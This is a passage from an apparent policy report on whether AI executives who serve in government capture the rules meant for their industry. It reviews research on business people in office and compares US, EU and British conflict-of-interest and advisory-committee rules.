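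People who want strict rules for honest reasons can end up helping companies that want them for profit. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the idea that bans on Sunday alcohol sales suited Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. The R Street Institute compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

David Sacks made the best-known accusation of this kind in October 2025, while he was the White House adviser on AI. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed the company for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement about a week later. He said start-ups were among the company's most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue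 below $500 million. He also said Anthropic preferred a single national standard to separate state laws.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that this law shuts out start-ups, but it does not rule out an advantage over larger rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want to turn what they already do into law so that competitors have to meet the same standard. The California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Anthropic had published its own policy in 2023. The law may therefore have cost Anthropic less than it cost a competitor without such a policy. That would mean the company benefited, but Sacks would also have to show that the rule moved away from the public interest, and requiring companies to disclose their safety plans does not obviously do that.

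Anthropic has not always pushed for stricter rules. Its 2024 warning against legislating too early concerned an earlier and more demanding California bill, SB 1047. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the bill would have required the largest AI companies to meet basic documentation and review requirements for a narrow class of advanced models, and large parts of the industry fought it hard. The governor vetoed it. If strict rules mainly protected big AI companies, more of them should have supported the bill.

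Experts in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One said companies had little reason to seek barriers to entry when training a leading model already cost a billion dollars. That reasoning applies to companies building the largest models, but it is less convincing for small firms that adapt existing models, because those firms could still face high compliance costs if a rule covered them.

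Companies and officials can also use the accusation of capture to weaken rules. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies that make it are sincere, and cite a study of how talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulating Boston's ride-for-hire industry. Sacks was an investor as well as an official, so he may have had his own reasons to oppose state rules. Such reasons would not make the accusation false, but it needs the same evidence as one against an executive in office.

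### Four questions for each case

To apply Carpenter and Moss's test to a particular office holder, an investigator can ask four questions:

1. What does the seat allow the holder to do?
2. What did the holder ask for?
3. What changed in the rule?
4. What else could explain the change?

The answer to the third question should include whether the change served the rule's stated aim, because an executive who improves a rule has not captured it.

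Suppose a country's digital ministry drafts a rule that requires an outside audit of each large AI model before release, to find dangerous faults. The deputy minister, who still runs an AI company, chairs the meetings where staff revise the draft, and the minister signs the final version. The deputy is therefore well placed to shape the draft but cannot issue the rule alone.

After the first meeting, the deputy emails the staff and asks them to let companies audit themselves because, as the email correctly says, the country has only three qualified auditors. The final rule lets companies assess their own models and requires an outside audit only after a serious incident. The change saves the deputy's company money and works against the ministry's aim of finding faults before release.

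Other explanations are possible. A month before the email, the finance ministry had complained about the shortage of auditors and proposed delaying the rule for two years. Two rival companies, with nobody in office, had asked for self-assessment in public comments. The governing party had promised voters less red tape, but its manifesto had also promised outside audits.

The shortage could explain a delay in the audits, but it is a poor reason to drop them permanently, and the manifesto does not explain that decision either. The remaining possible causes are the deputy and the two rivals, and the ministry's drafts could help show which was responsible. If self-assessment first appeared the day after the deputy's email, in the deputy's own words, the deputy probably caused the change. If the staff had already copied it from a rival's comment, the rule would be just as weak, but not because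 the deputy held office.

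## What studies of business people in office have measured

Economists and political scientists have long studied whether business people use public office to help their companies. Their data come from legislatures, city halls and advisory groups, and almost none concern AI. The studies are still useful here because they try to separate the effect of holding a seat from other possible causes of a company's success or a change in policy, which anyone alleging capture also has to do.

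### Two ways to isolate the effect of a seat

An event study measures how investors react to news. The researcher works out how a company's shares usually move with the market, then checks whether they moved differently when the news came out. The difference, called the abnormal return, is R − (a + bM), where R is the share's return on the day of the news, M is the market's return that day, and a and b describe how the share has followed the market in the past.

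Suppose a company's shares normally rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%, so a is zero and b is 1.5. On the day after its former chief executive wins a Senate seat, the market rises 2%. The shares should rise 3%, but they rise 5%, so the abnormal return is 2%. The next day the market is flat and the shares fall 0.5%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is 1.5%. If the company was worth $10 billion, investors apparently think the win is worth about $150 million to it.

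Investors can be wrong, and they may have expected the news. If winning a seat would raise a company's share price by 5% and investors already give its candidate an 80% chance, the price includes 4 points of that gain before anyone votes, and the victory adds only 1 point. Other news on the same day, such as a profit announcement, can also distort the measurement.

In a close-election comparison, also called a regression discontinuity design, researchers compare how companies perform after their directors narrowly win or narrowly lose an election. Suppose company directors run for a regional legislature. Comparing all the winners' firms with all the losers' firms would be misleading, because directors of large, well-connected firms may win more often and their firms may be growing faster anyway. Luck plays a large part in races that end at around 51% to 49%, so the firms of narrow winners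 and narrow losers should be alike on average. If the narrow winners' firms then increase their revenue by 30% over the term and the narrow losers' firms by 10%, the seat probably accounts for the 20-point gap.

When neither method fits, researchers often use matching, which compares companies or governments that looked similar beforehand. It can only account for differences that someone has measured.

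### What a legislative seat is worth to a company

Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, counted more than 500 company chief executives among the deputies to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Truex compared the deputies' companies with other Chinese companies, weighted to have similar finances before the 2008–2012 congress, and found that a seat added 1.5 percentage points to returns and 3 to 4 points to operating profit margin in a given year. For a company with $100 million in sales, the higher margin would mean another $3 million to $4 million in profit.

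Most of the gain seems to come from the reputation a seat brings, not necessarily from formal influence over policy. Deputies who keep a company job may have little of that influence. *The Personnel Foundation of Parliamentary Assertiveness*, a conference paper on how the NPC reviews laws, finds that full-time lawmakers propose more amendments than others and get a higher share of them adopted. If the same is true of AI, Liu Qingfeng's seat could be worth money to iFlytek even if Liu has never changed the wording of an AI law. One doubt about Truex's method is that Party leaders may give seats to executives whose companies they already intend to favour, which financial data from before the congress might not reveal.

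Studying close elections avoids much of this problem. Szakonyi's *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2017) applied this method to 2,703 Russian firms whose directors ran for subnational legislatures between 2004 and 2013. A director's win increased a firm's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15% over a term in office.

Szakonyi considered whether a seat makes a firm look more legitimate to the people who finance it or gets the firm access to bureaucrats, and the evidence supported access. The Russian and Chinese results therefore differ on the mechanism, but companies in neither country needed their director to write a law to benefit. In *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, the value of a seat fell markedly when more business people won seats in the legislature at the same time, which Szakonyi attributes to competition for the same benefits.

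Both countries have weak checks on officials, so the gains might be much smaller elsewhere. The best evidence for the United States comes from *Executives in Politics*, by Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang. They read the official biographies of 2,045 people who held federal elected office between 1980 and 2018. They classed 390 as business politicians, meaning that before their election they had founded, owned, chaired or run a for-profit company outside farming. Business politicians' share of federal elected offices rose from 13.3% in 1980 to 22.6% in 2018, with increases in both parties.

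The event study covered 80 election wins by executives of listed companies. From the day before the election to three days after it, the companies had an average abnormal return of 1.4%, or about $200 million each. That estimate is fairly fragile. Results across four time windows ranged from 0.9% to 1.8%, and only the 1.4% figure was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It fell to 0.8% when the influence of extreme returns was limited.

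The evidence is stronger for other companies in the same industry. Babenko and colleagues examined up to ten similar-sized competitors of each winner's company and found abnormal returns of 0.6% to 0.9%, which were statistically significant in three of the four windows. Steering contracts to a former employer would not help its rivals, so these gains suggest that investors expected benefits the companies would share, such as lighter regulation or a Congress that understood their business better.

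The study also suggests how a politician could deliver such benefits. Business politicians were more than twice as likely to join a congressional committee if it oversaw an industry they had worked in. Share prices rose by 1.1% to 2.3% around the time Congress passed bills these politicians had introduced. The study also found some evidence that companies gained more from an election when the winner owned a large stake in them. This is relevant to former AI executives who keep their shares, though the researchers describe the evidence as indirect.

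Companies seem to value having their own people in Congress. On average, a company's employees and political committee gave $53,000 to a company executive running for office. In years when no executive was running, they gave about $9,000 to the candidate they supported most. The executives' campaigns hardly increased internet searches for the company's name, which suggests that companies were not simply buying publicity.

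### How business politicians vote

A rise in share prices shows what investors expect from a politician, so Babenko and colleagues also examined what business politicians did in Congress. An interest group scores members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote the way it wants. The table shows how business politicians' scores differed from those of other members of their party. The last row uses a general measure of conservatism that runs from −100 to 100.

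| Score | Close elections | All elections |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Federation of America | −10.7 | −5.5 |
| AFL-CIO (trade unions) | −7.1 | −4.6 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| Conservatism | +11.2 | +5.1 |

The Chamber of Commerce result for close elections could be due to chance, and the union result is only weakly significant. Business politicians clearly voted against the consumer group's wishes more often, even when they had barely won. That is probably the outcome in this research closest to safety provisions, because consumer groups care about dangerous products. But the score combines many votes, and the study does not report votes on product safety separately.

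The researchers also counted any win by up to 10 percentage points as close. A candidate who wins by 55% to 45% has not won by luck, so voters' preferences may explain part of the difference. As a second check, they compared business politicians with the people who held the same seat before and after them. Voting patterns changed sharply when a business politician arrived and again when they left, which a constituency's long-term views do not easily explain.

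None of these findings shows that business politicians set out to help their old companies. Babenko and colleagues say their results provide no evidence about motives, and the politicians may simply be voting according to views they formed in business.

### Advisory seats and private access

Members of an advisory council have no vote, so any benefit to their companies has to come from advice, contacts or prestige. *To Advocate or Not to Advocate* (Bedendo and Siming, 2021) studied two councils of business leaders that advised President Trump in 2017, the Strategic and Policy Forum and the American Manufacturing Council. Twelve members of the two councils resigned between February and August, most of them after Trump's remarks about a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Trump then disbanded both councils. The study compared seven companies whose chief executives had resigned,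 including Intel and Tesla, with 19 whose chief executives had stayed.

On the first day investors could react to the resignation, shares in the seven companies had an average abnormal return of −0.83%, a combined loss of about $4.5 billion. By the end of the next day the loss had shrunk to 0.57% and was no longer statistically significant in most tests. Shares in the other 19 companies had an abnormal return of +0.38% on the day Trump disbanded the councils.

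Bedendo and Siming conclude that investors disliked losing political influence. In support, they show that the seven companies' shares had risen about 0.57% more than expected when their chief executives joined the councils. They also found that an open letter in which 30 chief executives urged Trump to stay in the Paris climate agreement had no significant effect on share prices, so investors do not seem to mind executives taking a public position when they lose little by it.

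The 19 other companies are a problem for this explanation because they also lost their seats when Trump disbanded the councils, yet their shares rose. Bedendo and Siming suggest that investors were relieved that these executives no longer had to take a side. If so, investors in the seven companies may have worried more about angering Trump than about losing a seat. With only seven companies, a sharp fall in one company's shares could also have changed the average considerably.

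*Federal Advisory Committees and Regulatory Flexibility*, a conference paper on small banks, comes closer to measuring the effect of holding a seat. It examines one of the 28 federal advisory groups on banking. The agency that set up the group fixed the dates when its membership would change, so a bank could not choose to join just as its business was picking up. The paper reports that banks with a member in the group became significantly more profitable.

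Profits also rose at banks that had no member in the group but made similar kinds of loans. The paper interprets the gains at members' banks as a sign that even a group without decision-making power can capture regulators to some degree. It interprets the wider gains as a sign that the group's advice led to better policy, but they could equally mean that the group won lighter rules for all banks of that type. Profits alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the results are preliminary.

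Executives can also get access to officials without holding office. Brown and Huang (2017), in *All the President's Friends*, used White House visitor records to identify 2,286 meetings between officials and executives of large and medium-sized listed companies from 2009 to 2015. From 10 trading days before a meeting to 40 days after it, the companies' shares rose about 0.87% more than the market. Over a slightly longer period, the gain was about 2.5% for meetings with the President and 2.7% for meetings with top aides. Cancelled meetings had no visible effect, though there were only 24.

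Many other events can affect a company's share price over 51 trading days, and executives might visit the White House when they know good news is coming. To deal with these problems, Brown and Huang used the 2016 election, which most people expected Hillary Clinton to win. Trump's victory suddenly made contacts in the Obama administration less useful. Over the next three days, shares of companies whose executives had visited the Obama White House returned about 0.8 percentage points less than those of otherwise similar companies.

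The companies also won more government contracts in the year after a visit than similar companies that had not visited. About two-thirds of the increase came from contracts awarded without full and open competition. The researchers estimate that the profit from these contracts explains only about 11% of the rise in share prices, so investors must have expected other benefits.

One possibility is that regulators treat the companies more leniently. Brown and Huang measured this by counting positive and negative words in news about each company's dealings with regulators. Positive articles became slightly more common after a visit, while the number of negative articles did not change significantly. The measure is crude. In one of their positive examples, a bank says it is pleased to have resolved an inquiry by the financial regulator, which may have been lenient or may have found little wrong.

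Ninety-one of the visits in the study were for meetings of presidential advisory boards, and the results held when the researchers excluded them. Executives therefore seem to benefit from meeting senior officials even without an advisory seat, which weakens the argument that removing executives from advisory boards would end their influence.

### How business people govern

A company can benefit from having one of its people in office even if policy doesn't change. Other researchers have directly studied what governments do when business people run them, mostly at city and state level.

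*Businesspeople as Policymakers* (Szakonyi, 2020) also studied Russia, using data on more than 33,000 mayors and legislators, town budgets and over a million public contracts. It again used close elections to compare business people with other politicians. Business people in office spent more on roads and transport but did not change spending on health and education. They did not reduce budget deficits, though people might expect experienced managers to do so. They also chose contractors by less competitive methods, particularly in construction, where corruption is common. Szakonyi concludes that they make government run "for business, rather than like a business".

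American mayors with business backgrounds show a similar preference for infrastructure. Kirkland (2021), in *Business owners and executives as politicians*, collected the backgrounds of 3,257 candidates for mayor in 263 cities and compared narrow winners with narrow losers. Mayors who had owned or run a business invested more in infrastructure and cut redistributive spending, which moves resources towards poorer residents. The results suggest this was not simply because more of them were Republicans.

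These changes can be good or bad, depending on what a city needs. Better roads can help residents as well as companies, so a voter may reasonably want a mayor who builds more of them. The changes show that a background in business can affect a government's priorities, even where the mayor gains nothing personally.

The strongest evidence in favor of business experience in office comes from state governors. Neumeier (2018), in *Do Businessmen Make Good Governors?*, used matching to compare governors with and without a business background. The sample included 446 governors who served between 1960 and 2009, 48 of whom had been in business (Public Affairs Council, *Do Business Leaders Make Good Governors?*, 2018). Under governors with a business background, annual income growth was 0.5 percentage points higher and unemployment was 0.6 points lower than under other governors. Income inequality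 was no different.

Neumeier also found that business people tend to become governor when a state's economy and finances are in trouble. This makes their effect hard to measure, because a state in a slump often recovers whoever is in charge. Matching is meant to correct for this by comparing states in similar trouble, but 48 governors is a small sample, and governors have limited control over a state's economy.

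Electing business people to California city councils made no detectable difference to total spending, revenue, the chance of a surplus or unemployment, according to *Business as usual* (Beach and Jones, 2016). The paper studied elections between 1995 and 2011, focusing on close races between one candidate with business experience and one without. Business people did no better or worse than others when they ran for re-election, so voters do not seem to have noticed benefits that the data missed. In a Gallup poll that the paper cites, 81% of Americans said the country would be better governed by people with business or management experience.

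The lack of an effect may be due to how Beach and Jones defined business experience. They searched the job descriptions on the ballot for words such as "owner" and "president", which puts the owner of a corner shop in the same group as the head of a large company. Business people may also have had little chance to use their skills, since a council member is usually one of five and a city manager carries out the council's decisions. That explanation may be weaker, because one member can matter. In related work on the same councils, Beach and Jones had found that narrowly electing a candidate who made a council more ethnically diverse led to a large fall in spending on public goods.

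### What carries over to AI

These researchers measured share prices, profits, budgets and voting records, but none measured an AI safety provision. Even the consumer group's scores cannot show whether a law on testing or incident reporting became weaker.

A company's gain also does not prove that the public lost. Suppose a regulator requires two nearly identical tests of every AI model, and an executive on its advisory council persuades the regulator to drop one. The executive's company saves $5 million a year and its shares rise. If the executive had instead persuaded the regulator to drop the only test that catches a dangerous fault, the savings and the rise in share price might have been the same. Someone has to examine the tests to tell the two cases apart. An executive could also do harm that never affects the share price, for example by keeping a safety problem off the agenda before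 investors have heard of it.

In Congress, business politicians who narrowly won voted differently from other narrow winners in the same party, so the objection that replacing an executive in office would change little seems at least partly wrong there. The finding is much less useful for appointed officials, because a president can choose them for their views.

Most AI executives in American government hold appointed posts, which are harder to study than elected ones. Researchers can compare candidates who narrowly won an election with those who narrowly lost, but for appointments they would need something like a list of people the president almost chose. They can run event studies of share prices around appointments, but the largest AI companies are so valuable that the effect would be difficult to detect. A gain of $200 million, the average in the congressional study, would be 0.01% of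 a company worth $2 trillion, far less than its shares move on an ordinary day. A venture capital firm such as David Sacks's Craft Ventures has no publicly traded shares to study.

The ways companies benefited are more likely to apply to AI than the size of the benefits. An AI company could gain prestige from its chief executive's seat, as Chinese companies did, or easier access to officials, as Russian firms did. It might then win contracts or get quicker answers from an agency without any safety rule changing. Critics who find that a company profited from an executive's post should check for these explanations before concluding that the executive weakened a rule.

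In Russia, a seat was worth less when many business people had one, so rival companies on a council such as PCAST may limit the favours any one of them can get. In the United States, competitors in the same industry gained together when an executive won office. A council with many AI executives could therefore do little for any single company but still help the whole industry.

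## Conflict-of-interest rules for people who hold both roles

Studies of business people in office can rarely show why an official acted in a particular way. Conflict-of-interest rules avoid this problem because they apply before the official acts, whenever the official has something to gain or lose, so nobody has to prove a motive.

### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest exists when an official has a private interest that could sway an official judgement, whether or not it does. McComas and colleagues (2005), writing about scientists who advise the US government, include professional and personal interests as well as financial ones.

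Suppose an official who owns shares in an AI developer has to decide whether large models need an outside audit. She has a conflict of interest even if she requires the audit and loses money. If she drops the audit in exchange for $50,000 from the developer, that is corruption. Her colleague owns no shares, but he has a bias of outlook because he has spent 20 years building AI products and thinks audits are a waste of time. Selling shares or withdrawing from the decision can deal with her conflict, but neither would change his opinion of audits.

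### The United States criminal statute

The main American rule is a criminal law, the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), usually known by its number, 18 U.S.C. 208. It applies to officers and employees of the executive branch, including temporary ones, but not to members of Congress. An official breaks it when four conditions are met:

1. The official takes part personally and substantially, which can mean just giving advice.
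2. The subject is a "particular matter", such as a contract, an application or a rule for one industry.
3. The official has a financial interest in the matter, or a spouse, minor child, business partner, employer or prospective employer does.
4. The official knows about that interest.

Under the third condition, a sitting executive's company always counts, even if the executive owns no shares in it. A former executive's old company counts only if the executive or a close relative still has money in it, or if the executive is arranging to return. A wilful breach can lead to up to five years in prison.

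Officials can comply with the law without selling their shares. They can recuse themselves, which means stepping aside from a decision because of a personal interest in it, or get a waiver.

Suppose the chief executive and largest shareholder of an AI company joins a government advisory committee. If the committee discusses whether an agency should buy the company's software, the chief executive must step aside.

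Members of advisory committees may work on a matter that affects a whole class of companies, such as an incident-reporting rule for all developers of large models, even if their employer is one of them. HHS, the US health department, explains in its ethics training that the matter must not affect that employer in a special way. This exemption covers an interest that comes from a job, but not one that comes from owning the employer's shares. A salaried manager with no shares could therefore help write the reporting rule, while a chief executive who owns shares would need a waiver.

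The subject of a general committee report on AI's risks to society is probably too broad to be a "particular matter", so the statute would not apply. The law is therefore weakest when the agenda is being set, a stage where most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought industry had influence.

### Temporary officials and ethics waivers

Many outside advisers are special government employees, whom the government hires for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They may keep their outside jobs, and a private employer may continue to pay them for the time they spend on government work, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025).

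The 130-day limit can allow someone to serve for much longer than 130 calendar days. By Senator Warren's count, someone who started on 20 January 2025 and worked every business day would have reached day 130 on 25 July. Someone who worked two days a week would never reach it. Officials and their critics can disagree about which days count. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive branch ethics rules, issued guidance in October 2024 on how to count travel days. Warren and seven colleagues in Congress questioned whether David Sacks, who also held ethics waivers, had exceeded the limit.

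An ethics waiver is written permission for an official to act on a matter that involves the official's financial interests. The U.S. Code sets two main tests for granting a waiver. Under the general test, the official must first fully disclose the interest. The person responsible for the appointment must then decide that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work.

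The other test applies only to special government employees on advisory committees, and it is easier to pass. The appointing official certifies that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. *Individual Waivers*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows an agency to do this while it is still considering someone for a seat. Someone with a very large shareholding could fail the general test but pass this one if the government's need for their services were great enough.

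The public can ask for copies of both kinds of waiver, but the administration that wants the adviser also decides whether the conflict is acceptable. For committees the President creates, an executive order gives that decision to the White House counsel, who is the President's lawyer.

A waiver from January 2025 shows how an agency may apply these tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, let a committee member join a meeting on an injection for leg pain. The member owned shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing companies. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the FDA took into account that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. The founder of an AI company may have almost all their investments in one firm, in which case this argument would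 not support a waiver.

### Balance and openness

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates advisory committees as well as their members. It covers almost any group that the President or an agency sets up for advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, as Feinstein and Hemel (2020) explain in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*. Committees must normally announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and keep detailed minutes, and anyone interested may submit a statement. The act also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by "any special interest" or by the official who appoints the members, according to *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), from the Administrative Conference of the United States.

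The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover every group that advises the President. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that a group of officials advising the President can bring outsiders into its meetings without coming under the act, as long as the outsiders have no vote or veto. A White House task force on AI could therefore consult executives in private. A commission with outside members is less likely to be exempt, and in 2020 a federal judge applied the act to the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired.

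### Personal judgement and representation

American agencies appoint some advisers for their own judgement and others to represent a group, such as an industry or its customers. Those appointed for their judgement are usually special government employees, so section 208 applies to them. It does not apply to representatives, who generally do not count as government employees.

The FDA's two committees on opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members and may also have one industry representative, who cannot vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. This arrangement makes clear whom the representative speaks for. The danger is that an agency could put an AI chief executive on a council as a representative, which would remove the duty to step aside even though the executive would have just as much to gain.

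In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed. Drug companies can still have indirect ties to other members. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings of drug committees between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 10.7% of the meetings, the money came from the maker of the drug under review.

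The real figures are probably higher, because the researchers assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they found none. They did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote. An AI council could have the same problem if AI companies funded the groups its civil society members came from.

### European and British rules

The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its expert groups, which advise it on drafting and applying laws. Under rules it adopted in 2016, people who join in a personal capacity must act independently and in the public interest, and must declare their interests, which the Commission publishes. A conflict can include anything that others might reasonably think would compromise a member's independence, so the European definition is wider than the one in American criminal law. People who represent a shared interest, such as an industry, do not have to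 be independent, but they or their organisations must be in the EU's public register of lobbyists.

Britain relies on codes of conduct. Under the Seven Principles of Public Life, people in public office, paid or unpaid, must declare and resolve their private interests. Members of scientific advisory committees have their own code of practice, under which they register their interests and declare relevant ones at meetings. Ministers can appoint an unpaid adviser directly, without the open competition that an independent commissioner regulates, and the department then has to decide how to handle any conflict. Britain has no equivalent of section 208, so an adviser who ignores a conflict is more likely to lose the post than to face prosecution.

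| Role | Disclose | Recuse | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senior full-time official | Yes, publicly | Yes, unless exempt or waived | Sometimes, as a way to comply |
| US special government employee on a committee | Yes, usually in confidence | Yes, unless exempt or waived | Rarely |
| US industry representative | Not under section 208 | No | No |
| EU expert in a personal capacity | Yes, publicly | If the Commission finds a conflict | No general duty |
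| EU representative of an interest | Through the lobbying register | No | No |
| British unpaid adviser | Yes, to the department | Expected under the codes | Only if the department asks |

### Balance in practice

Feinstein and Hemel tested whether American committees meet the duty of balance. They drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who had served on advisory committees between 1997 and 2017. They looked up each person's political donations in a database that places donors on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The database had scores for 1,081 of the 2,500.

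The members leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. New appointees were about 0.6 points further right under a president with George W. Bush's politics than under one with Barack Obama's, roughly the distance between Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator. Members' politics did not follow those of Congress, even on committees that Congress had created.

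Donors may be more partisan than the 57% of members who had no score. The study also measured members' politics rather than their business ties, so a politically balanced committee could still consist entirely of executives. Even so, the law does little to stop presidents from choosing advisers who agree with them. Feinstein and Hemel suggest that more specific membership rules, such as a required partisan balance, could make committees more useful to Congress. A similar rule for AI committees could reserve some seats for people with no financial tie to a developer.

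The study also found that Republican administrations rely more on policy committees at agencies with liberal permanent staff, and Democratic administrations at agencies with conservative staff. An executive on such a committee may therefore be competing for a minister's attention with the agency's own experts, who could otherwise have checked the executive's advice.

### Financial ties and votes on drugs

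Drug advisory committees provide the best evidence on whether a financial tie changes an adviser's advice, because members vote on specific questions and their ties are on record. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members with and without financial ties, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

It reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and an odds ratio of 2 means a tie doubles those odds. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if 60% of members without ties voted for a drug.

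| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Votes for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| To the drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| To the drug's maker only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Advisory board seat, for the maker only | 4.97 | 88% |

The small difference for members with ties to both sides could easily be due to chance. The other two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, because a company may choose advisers who already think well of its drug.

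A later study, Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), found weaker effects. Committee members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, explained votes better than financial ties did. The two studies may be compatible, because combining all kinds of ties can hide the effect of being tied to one company.

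Most AI executives in public office resemble the drug advisers with ties to a single company, except that their stake is usually far larger than a consulting fee. Owning shares in several AI companies may not reduce the conflict at all when a rule applies to the whole industry. Dropping an expensive safety test, for example, could save money for every AI company in an investor's portfolio. This differs from the position of drug advisers who worked for both a drug's maker and its rivals. Approving one company's drug can hurt its rivals, so ties to both pull in opposite directions.

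### Whether strict rules drive experts away

The main objection to strict rules is that they exclude the people who know most. Changes to the rules for the FDA's drug advisory committees were a test of this. Congress tightened those rules in 2007, in a law that capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant, and loosened them in 2012. GAO's 2008 report *FDA Advisory Committees* found that the experts the FDA wanted were largely those drug companies wanted for their research. FDA officials and former committee members told GAO that experts without conflicts were hard to recruit.

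But the FDA had not searched very widely for candidates. Officials considered word of mouth the most effective way to recruit, and GAO concluded that broader outreach might have helped. Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reported that five years after the law tightened the rules, the FDA had reduced its vacancies but was still missing its targets.

The strongest support for the objection is the committees' loss of expertise. According to *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, the 2007 law sharply reduced members' average expertise and unintentionally increased votes to approve drugs. People who wanted to keep drug companies' allies off the committees presumably expected fewer approvals. The rise in approvals is weaker evidence because the drugs under review may also have changed over the period.

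In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) argue that members with financial ties give better advice. They treated the FDA's final decision as the right answer, and found that members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve a drug. But the FDA sees the committee's vote before it decides. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that the agency followed its advisers in most cases, and that when the two disagreed, the agency was more often the one favouring approval. Members who lean towards approval would therefore tend to match the FDA's decisions even if their judgement was no better. The institute that published Golec and Cooper's report had a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers.

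Congress removed the cap in 2012. According to Medical Xpress (2013), Susan Wood and Jillian Mador of George Washington University warned that panels could fill with members who had financial ties, and said that the drug industry had made the change a top priority. The FDA has since granted few waivers. GAO found that the share of meeting participants with a waiver ranged from zero to almost 4% a year from 2015 to 2024. At 17 opioid committee meetings between 2018 and 2025, the FDA issued 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver.

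These figures suggest that the FDA can run its committees without many waivers. They cannot show how many good candidates the agency never invited, or how many declined a seat because of the rules. The need for waivers also varies by field. The cancer drugs committee received 24 between June 2018 and September 2024, while nine other drug committees received none.

A near-ban on financial ties can deprive a committee of expertise, but the evidence does not show that people tied to a single company need a vote. The FDA invites guest speakers, who can present information without a formal waiver even if they have a conflict. They must disclose their interests to the agency, which can withdraw the invitation, and must acknowledge any conflict on the record. An AI council could hear from a chief executive in the same way and leave the recommendation to members without a stake.

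Experts without a conflict of interest may be harder to find in AI than in medicine. Many doctors and university researchers can judge a drug trial, while much of the knowledge about the largest AI models stays inside a few companies. Still, some people have given up company pay or shares to join Britain's AI Security Institute. American rules make selling shares harder for temporary officials, known as special government employees. Unlike full-time officials, they cannot apply to postpone the tax on their gains when they sell assets to avoid a conflict.

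### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced the SGE Ethics Enforcement and Reform Act in 2025 to tighten the rules for special government employees. In a case like Sacks's, the bill would have required the ethics office to agree before the White House granted a waiver. It would also have made the official's financial disclosure public and required recusal from more matters affecting the official's investments, according to Warren's office.

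In March 2026 GAO criticised how little the FDA tells the public about its decisions on conflicts. The agency had withdrawn its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and still had not replaced it, more than 13 years after a law required new guidance. GAO recommended that the agency set a deadline for the new guidance and explain in the meantime how it makes these decisions, and the health department agreed. The FDA also lets some members take part despite ties that only give the appearance of a conflict, such as a close relationship with a company. It gave 123 of these permissions between fiscal 2018 and 2024 and does not publish them, although it does publish waivers.

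The ethics office has become less active. It listed 16 legal advisories for 2024, two for 2025 and, by August, one for 2026, which dealt with extensions for filing financial disclosures. The number of advisories is a crude measure of activity, since an office can enforce old guidance without writing more. President Trump removed the office's director in February 2025, and the office reported in June 2026 that he had nominated Michael Chamberlain for the post. The bill's requirement that the office approve waivers would offer little protection if a president could replace a director who refused to approve one.

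## AI executives in China's legislature and political advisory body

China gives seats in its national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and its political advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), to people who still run technology companies. It relies more on Communist Party control than on ethics rules to limit what they do in those seats, whereas American conflict-of-interest law is meant to keep officials out of decisions that affect their own finances. Lei Jun, who runs the phone and electric car maker Xiaomi, is an NPC deputy. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, is a member of the CPPCC. Both bodies hold their annual meetings in March, known together as the Two Sessions.

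### How executives get their seats

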